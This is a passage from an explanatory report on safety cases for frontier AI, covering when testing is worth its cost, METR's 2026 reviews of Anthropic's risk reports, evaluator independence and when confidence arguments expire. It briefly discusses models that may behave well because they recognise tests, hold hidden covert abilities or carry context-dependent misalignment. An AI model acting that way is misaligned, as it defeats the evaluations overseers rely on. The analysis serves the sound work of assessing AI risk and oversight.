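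A filter or a restricted customer list protects people even if the model turns out to be good at hacking, while a trial or a larger test only helps the developer find out whether it is.

With a filter in place, the developer has to show that the filter would stop the model from helping a non-expert break in, rather than that the model can't help. This requires tests of the filter and a confidence argument for those tests. The hacking score becomes a minor part of the case, so doubts about it matter less.

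### How much effort a doubt deserves

An author could always run another test. To decide when to stop, Hawkins and colleagues propose that the effort spent on a deficit should reflect the risk it carries. Experts estimate that risk by asking how likely events are to make the assertion false, and how much a false assertion would damage the main safety argument. By this rule, the word processor in the insulin pump example deserves very little effort.

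Hawkins and colleagues state the rule only in words. A rough numerical version is that a test is worth running if

cost < p × q × L × d

Here p is the chance that the claim is false, q is the chance that serious harm follows if it is false, L is the size of the loss, and d is the chance that the test reveals the problem in time to prevent the harm.

The hypothetical developer could run its 60 tasks five times each, with 200 million tokens per attempt, for about $12,000. Suppose p is 30%, d is 50% and L is $1 billion, which the outside reviewers of DeepMind's case counted as a severe loss. The answer then depends on q.

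| Chance that harm follows if the claim is false | Most that the test is worth |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $150,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $15,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1,500 |

The test is worth its cost if q is 1 in 10,000 but not if it is 1 in 100,000, and nobody has the data to tell which is right. For a catastrophe that could kill millions of people, L is so large that almost any test is worth its cost, so the rule gives the developer no point at which to stop testing.

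The rule also works badly when different people bear the cost and the risk. The developer pays for the test and loses sales during the delay, while strangers would suffer most of the harm. A developer that counts only its own losses will stop testing too early.

A developer can also work on the wrong doubts. The hypothetical developer could spend a million dollars on token budgets without learning anything about the two routes to harm that its tasks leave out. When the harm is severe, the rule is more useful for ranking doubts than for deciding whether to accept them.

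### A survey of 16 staff

METR's public reviews of Anthropic show outsiders weighing this kind of doubt. Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause several kinds of catastrophe. In three reviews from 2026, METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was low or very low but found fault with the argument.

The first review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, came out in May and covered one section of the February report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. According to the review, Anthropic's task-based tests were saturated, so its case relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

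The decisive doubt was whether such a survey could show much about the risk. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Even if all 16 people had answered "no" to a question, the share of similar staff who would answer "yes" could be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence.

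METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Correcting this would raise the 17% only to 18%, but a reader who finds one such error has reason to check the other figures. METR further objected that Anthropic considered only full automation, although AI that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it could also contribute to a catastrophe.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because its own later tests had found that the model could not do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them. The second reason resembles the missing field reports in the insulin pump example, but is stronger here because many people had used the model and would have had reason to publicise doing so. However, a company that automated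 its own research might keep quiet about it.

Both pieces of evidence appeared after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. They justified METR's conclusion in May but could not have justified Anthropic's decision to release it.

METR recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, and evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. It expected Anthropic to revise the report and published a second review that anticipated the changes. But it told readers to treat the first review as its verdict on the report it had received.

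### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's next report, published in August 2026, covered the models it had on 15 July. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the report raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the misalignment case has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Another is that severe misalignment that is both unknown to Anthropic and present in most situations is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with four others:

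- Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experiments in which Anthropic deliberately designed training to cause trouble suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training of these particular models is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- Anthropic's tests of the models' alignment suggest that it is unlikely.

None of the four arguments alone is strong enough to support "very unlikely", so the conclusion requires them to have different weaknesses. But at least two may share a weakness. A model that behaves well because it recognises tests would make the alignment tests unreliable, and earlier models may have misled Anthropic in the same way.

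METR reviewed this part of the report in October. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This last doubt was decisive because if a misaligned model would have produced much the same results as an aligned one, the results have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and can't distinguish between them. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

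METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. Its conclusion therefore rested mainly on an inability argument, which is closest to the first of Anthropic's eight claims. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the case that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes.

The models' limited ability was also part of the reason a year earlier, when METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. This reason weakens as models become more capable, so Anthropic needs better evidence about alignment or safeguards before it stops being credible.

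### An early-warning threshold

The third review in the same August report covered automated research. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for how much AI speeds up the company's progress. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The less definite private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

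In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because companies set early-warning thresholds to be crossed before the risk is high.

METR published a wider assessment on the same day, 5 November. Most of its team thought that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Their main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions that fitted the data about equally well gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. These estimates are too uncertain to show whether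 the true figure is above or below the threshold of 2. The cautious rule for an early warning is to act once the interval reaches the threshold.

It is harder to tell which evidence METR relied on to conclude that the risk was low because, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative about risk. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who saw it might not reach the same conclusion.

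Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further than the review and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

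In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because the threshold applies whether the company observes the speed-up or expects it.

### Who accepts the doubt

METR could criticise Anthropic's reasons but could not stop a release. Anthropic itself decided to accept the remaining doubt. An outside review can still show the public whether that decision was reasonable, depending on what the reviewers saw and what they were free to publish. Those terms changed several times during 2026.

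| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, and ten business days of access to the model | Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text |
| Review of the misalignment case, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part, and redacted nothing |
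| Assessment of research speed-up, November | Scores of unreleased models, training data on them, and interviews, but no use of the models themselves | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
| Embedded team, from October | Access like an employee's, with company equipment and internal tools | Anthropic can't veto conclusions but can require some redactions |

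METR (2026) describes the Mythos 5.1 evaluation as unpaid and preliminary. The evaluation relied mainly on information from Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their October review relatively lightweight. They made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not change any conclusion.

The embedded team follows a commitment that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in September. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It wants evaluators to see that material and publish reasoned conclusions. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices and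 that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Under a veto, readers can't tell whether the published reviews are a fair sample of those METR wrote. Redaction leaves the conclusion visible but hides the reasons for it, so readers have to trust the reviewer's judgement. That is easier to accept if the reviewer can say where the redactions are and whether the conclusions depend on them, as METR could in November.

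Readers who rely on METR's judgement also need to know how independent it is. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the title's question with "No" and gives several reasons:

- METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.
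- METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands.
- METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money.
- Its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving paid for, and Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic.
- Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the new terms. METR's published record suggests that it doesn't simply defer to the company. It judged one report inadequate and called another far from adequate. It also questioned Anthropic's account of its own threshold five days before the company declared that threshold met. But METR accepted the low rating for catastrophic risk every time, and we can't tell from its published reviews whether a reviewer more distant from Anthropic would have done the same.

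The objections about staff numbers and revocable access are harder to answer. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, which adds people but gives none of them authority over a release. After its 2025 review, METR said its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the process.

Accepting a doubt means little if rejecting it has no consequence. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a criticism from Nathan Calvin that version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, a reviewer who found the remaining doubt unacceptable could not cite a rule requiring Anthropic to act on that judgment.

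OpenAI ties its safety arguments to specific decisions. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company says that it now uses safety cases and requires one review before staff can use a research model and another before release. The review before staff use matters because a model can do harm inside a company long before the public sees it. Anthropic's August report likewise covered a model that the company had not released. Each stage also gives reviewers a chance to reject a weak confidence argument, though whether they do depends on their independence and the standard they apply.

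### Keeping doubts on the record

An author who accepts a doubt should state it in the case. Anthropic partly does this in its August report, which lists four limitations of the misalignment case: models may have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes, they may change suddenly as they grow, they may be more aware of tests than Anthropic has detected, and they may have kinds of misalignment that appear only in certain contexts and are harder to find than expected.

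*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026) rebuilt DeepMind's scheming case around control measures and kept many of the original defeaters on record. Later readers can see why each of these doubts matters less than it did, and can reopen it if a safeguard fails.

Publishing weaknesses could help an attacker and may give critics material. But leaving out doubt can mislead the public. For example, Anthropic publicly put its speed-up estimate on one side of 2, while the company privately thought the other side was plausible.

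A long list of admitted doubts can also make an argument look more rigorous than it is. DeepMind named many of its own defeaters but did not estimate the risk they left. The record therefore needs to state why each doubt was accepted, who accepted it, and what that person had seen.

### When the argument expires

A confidence argument holds for a particular model, test setup and period. When Anthropic revised its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed the versions of 11 February and 3 March separately and promised another review if the public version changed in ways that affected its opinions. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report instead claimed to cover future models within a stated scope. This avoids writing a new argument for each small update, but somebody has to check that a new model falls within the scope.

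A fixed date is the simplest limit. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months, with external review only in certain circumstances. Reviews take time. METR's November review appeared 113 days after the August report's coverage ended, close to the four months that DeepMind had allowed for its own case.

Faster progress shortens the life of an inability argument. A margin that would have lasted six months at the earlier rate of progress lasts three months if progress is twice as fast. It lasts about four and a half months if progress is 1.3 times as fast and two months if it is 3 times as fast, both of which METR's team considered possible. METR's estimate concerns one company and well-specified tasks, so it is only a guide to other abilities. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,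 a METR update from 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. A developer may therefore lose its margin at about the same time as it loses the ability to notice the loss.

Certain events should end a confidence argument early, but this works only if someone notices them. The commentary on Anthropic's August report says that the company disclosed a gap it had missed for eleven months in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous use. It then raised its earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. A condition such as "reopen if the classifier fails" would not have helped during those months. Routine checks of the classifiers would have helped, because they don't depend on anyone suspecting a problem.

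The invented developer can now make a decision about each doubt.

| Doubt | Decision | When to reopen or repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has measured the score above 20 million tokens | Not accepted: test at 200 million | A new scaffold does much better on a public test, or token prices fall sharply |
| The training data may contain near-copies of the tasks | Accepted for the inability claim, because remembered answers could only raise the score | Anyone uses the score for a trend or a comparison with people |
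| The scoring program rejects correct flags with extra text | Removed: fix the program and regrade every run without showing the old verdicts | The program or the model's answer format changes |
| Sixty tasks leave a wide margin of error | Not accepted: write 240 more tasks | The developer changes the threshold |
| The tasks leave out deception and attacks through known flaws | Not accepted: run a trial with non-experts | Attackers start to use another route |

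The developer accepts only one of the five doubts as it stands, so it postpones the public release. It offers the model instead to a few security firms, whose staff already have the skills of an apprentice or better, and monitors how they use it. The claim about non-experts then matters much less, but the developer has to show that the firms are genuine, that nobody else is using their accounts, and that the monitoring works. The decision expires after two months or when the developer updates the model, whichever comes first. Because the developer would lose money if the limited release had to stop, it also asks an outside reviewer to check the account records.
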